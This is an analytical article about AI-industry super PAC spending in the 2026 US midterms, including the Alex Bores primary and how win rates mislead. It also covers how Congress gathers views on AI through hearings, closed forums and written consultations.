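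| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected, early November | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to Stan. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman gave $25 million in 2026, then backed out of a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees objected. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, part of the rival network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic gave company money, whereas Brockman donated personally.

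Anthropic has stipulated that its gifts to the network's nonprofit can't pay for election work, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That limits the company's direct role in elections, but its gifts could still help indirectly if they cover other costs, freeing more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

The spending totals are also less exact than they look. The two networks' figures add up to at least $117 million, but in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs. She tracks spending for and against House and Senate candidates, and the larger figures probably include other spending. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

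### Why the success rates can't be compared

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's 59 per cent. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would almost certainly have won anyway. These invented figures show how two networks with identical records in close races could produce the same totals:

| | Safe seats won | Close races won | All races won |
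|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 34 of 34 | 7 of 14 | 41 of 48 |
| Network B | 3 of 3 | 7 of 14 | 10 of 17 |

Both networks win half of their close races, which is what we would expect from tossing a coin.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

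However, a seat that is safe in November can still have a close primary. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won hers after a Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help her. If that money decided the primary, Public First deserves credit for her seat, even though the general election was safe.

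A fairer test would compare each result with an independent forecast made before the network got involved. If a network backed candidates who each had a 30 per cent chance and half of them won, it would have done far better than a network that backed candidates who each had a 95 per cent chance and saw 85 per cent of them win.

Leading the Future can now win at most 42 of its 48 races. PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026) reported on November 11 that Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith had lost to Colom, a Democrat, in one of the network's two races that had been uncalled. Most of the network's riskier picks also lost. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina each lost after its Republican arm spent more than $500,000 to support them. That arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who also lost.

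### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. In June, he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 per cent of the vote.

Rogelberg reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, while super PACs that favour AI safety spent $19 million to support him. Public First accounted for about $15 million of that, according to Stan, though Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies slightly less. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, contributed $10 million to help Lasher. If we count the attacks on Bores as help for Lasher, the two men had roughly equal support from these donors, with $19 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher.

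The attacks may not have affected the result. They are the simplest explanation for the defeat, and NDTV Profit calls the defeat perhaps the network's highest-profile achievement, but Lasher was already expected to win, according to Rogelberg.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, thinks Leading the Future's attacks on Bores backfired. He says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The day before the vote, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) also noted that Bores had risen while under attack.

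But little-known candidates often start in single digits and rise as voters learn their names, and the $19 million spent in support of Bores probably helped voters learn his. To credit the backlash for his rise, Calvin would need to show that Bores gained more than a similar candidate would have with the same money and no attackers.

Lasher also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on building data centres, and he said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company. His win is therefore no evidence that Manhattan's Democrats opposed regulation. Leading the Future had spent $8 million, and the seat still went to another supporter of the RAISE Act.

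The spending makes more sense as a signal to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this is partly what the groups spending the money are doing. Leading the Future wanted politicians to expect an attack if they promoted regulation without the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect support.

### A bad year for Republicans

Many Democrats campaigned against data centres and technology billionaires in November, and Miller and colleagues describe the results as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. Graham's defeat seems to support this, since her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024.

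But Republicans lost almost everywhere. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The cost of living was the top concern among people who abandoned Trump, according to Weekend Reading's *Midterms Debrief with G. Elliott Morris*. The political scientist Jake Grumbach argues in The New Republic's *Transcript* that a party's candidates now tend to do well or badly together across the country.

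Other states make Graham's defeat look less unusual. Trump had won Mississippi by 20 points, but Colom, a Democrat, won its Senate seat after campaigning on living costs and health care. Kansas also elected a Democrat, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 there, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Graham lost despite the $4.8 million, but there is little reason to think the money caused her defeat, since Republicans lost apparently safe seats with and without much AI spending.

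The Democratic wave also affected the networks' win records. Public First supported candidates from both parties and did better with its Democrats than with its Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A network could have won most of its close races in 2026 just by backing Democrats.

In California's 34th District, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules, spent more than $1 million against the incumbent, Jimmy Gomez, and he lost. Both finalists were Democrats, so the wave can't explain his defeat. But a single race is weak evidence that the spending made the difference, because voters could have had many other reasons to replace him.

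Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, were elected to Congress with help from Public First. Whether or not Public First's money decided their races, they will know more than most new members about how companies respond to such bills.

### Did the money change opinion or conduct?

The advertisements probably didn't change many people's views of AI, because many of them hardly mentioned it. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups mostly promised to fight Trump and only occasionally mentioned their own industries. A voter who saw such an advertisement might have changed her mind about the candidate without learning that the AI industry was involved.

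Even the effect on candidates is often small. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choices in general elections was zero. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. That gives some support to Leading the Future's decision to focus on primaries, where it spent $27.38 million, according to UA.News.

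News about the spending may have drawn more attention to AI than the advertisements did. Bores said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). But Bores lost, so he has a reason to say this, and AI was in the news for many other reasons in 2026. To separate these influences, researchers would need to have asked the same voters about AI before and after the campaign, in Manhattan and in similar districts without such a race.

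Some politicians who benefited from the money didn't do what its donors wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Representative Jimmy Panetta of California took a position closer to the network's, but the network may have chosen him because he already held it.

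Threats didn't stop everyone either. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios. But politicians who defy a threat are easier to notice than those who quietly abandon a bill. A better test would be to compare how many AI bills state legislators introduced before and after the attack on Bores, and to check whether the number fell most among those who planned to run for Congress.

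The clearest change in behaviour came from the industry. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge, though Leading the Future still had $34 million at that point, Bot Mutiny reports. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The network itself said that primaries are a better place to influence candidates' approach to AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, where Brockman is president, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

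Giving money to sure winners can still buy access. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. Leading the Future may therefore benefit from backing safe candidates in ways that a win rate doesn't measure, especially if it mainly wants to stop or weaken a law.

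### Hearings, briefings and written comments

From January, Democrats will run the Senate's committees and choose most of their witnesses. After the election, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked about how many subpoenas technology executives would receive, according to Miller and colleagues. Lawmakers also hear from experts at private briefings, and agencies ask for written comments. The setting affects who gets heard and whether anyone can challenge them.

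| Setting | Who took part | Who could challenge them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Altman, an IBM executive and the AI researcher Gary Marcus | Senators and other witnesses, in public | A proposal for licensing, but no law |
| AI Insight Forums, autumn 2023 | More than 150 invited guests at nine closed meetings | Mostly the other guests | A plan that sought $32 billion a year for research and left most rules to committees |
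| Commerce Department consultation, 2023 | Anyone who wanted to write; over 1,400 comments | Nobody directly | A report that recommended independent audits of high-risk systems |

A hearing works best when witnesses disagree. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about his greatest fear and suggested that it might be job losses. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and Altman admitted that he was most afraid of the industry causing significant harm to the world. The senators might not have got that answer if Altman had been the only witness.

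Two years later, Altman appeared before a committee chaired by Senator Ted Cruz, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. He had proposed licensing in 2023, but now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. The other witnesses also came from industry, so none of them had Marcus's reason to press him on the change.

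Private meetings are harder to judge. The evening before his 2023 hearing, Altman had dinner with about 60 House members and demonstrated ChatGPT. Members can ask basic questions at such an event without embarrassing themselves on television, but critics who aren't invited can't correct the answers.

The AI Insight Forums, which Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer organized with three colleagues, included critics. At the first one, Tristan Harris, who campaigns against harmful technology, said his group had used Meta's Llama 2 model to get instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg answered that people could already find such information online. The public knows about this exchange only because people in the room described it to reporters.

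Schumer announced that everyone at that meeting had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. His question was even vaguer than those in most polls that find huge majorities for regulation, and it didn't help senators choose between licensing and a voluntary scheme. Senator Josh Hawley stayed away, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to excluding the press.

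Written consultations are open to far more people, but the number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion because commenters are self-selected and comments can be fraudulent. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake.

Officials may also respond more to some groups than to others. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on federal rules and found that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. Companies can afford lawyers who propose exact wording, so their comments may be easier to use. In 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in a White House consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. The resulting plan told federal agencies to consider a state's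 AI rules when deciding on funding. This partly met OpenAI's request, but the Trump administration already disliked state AI laws and might have written the same thing without the comment.
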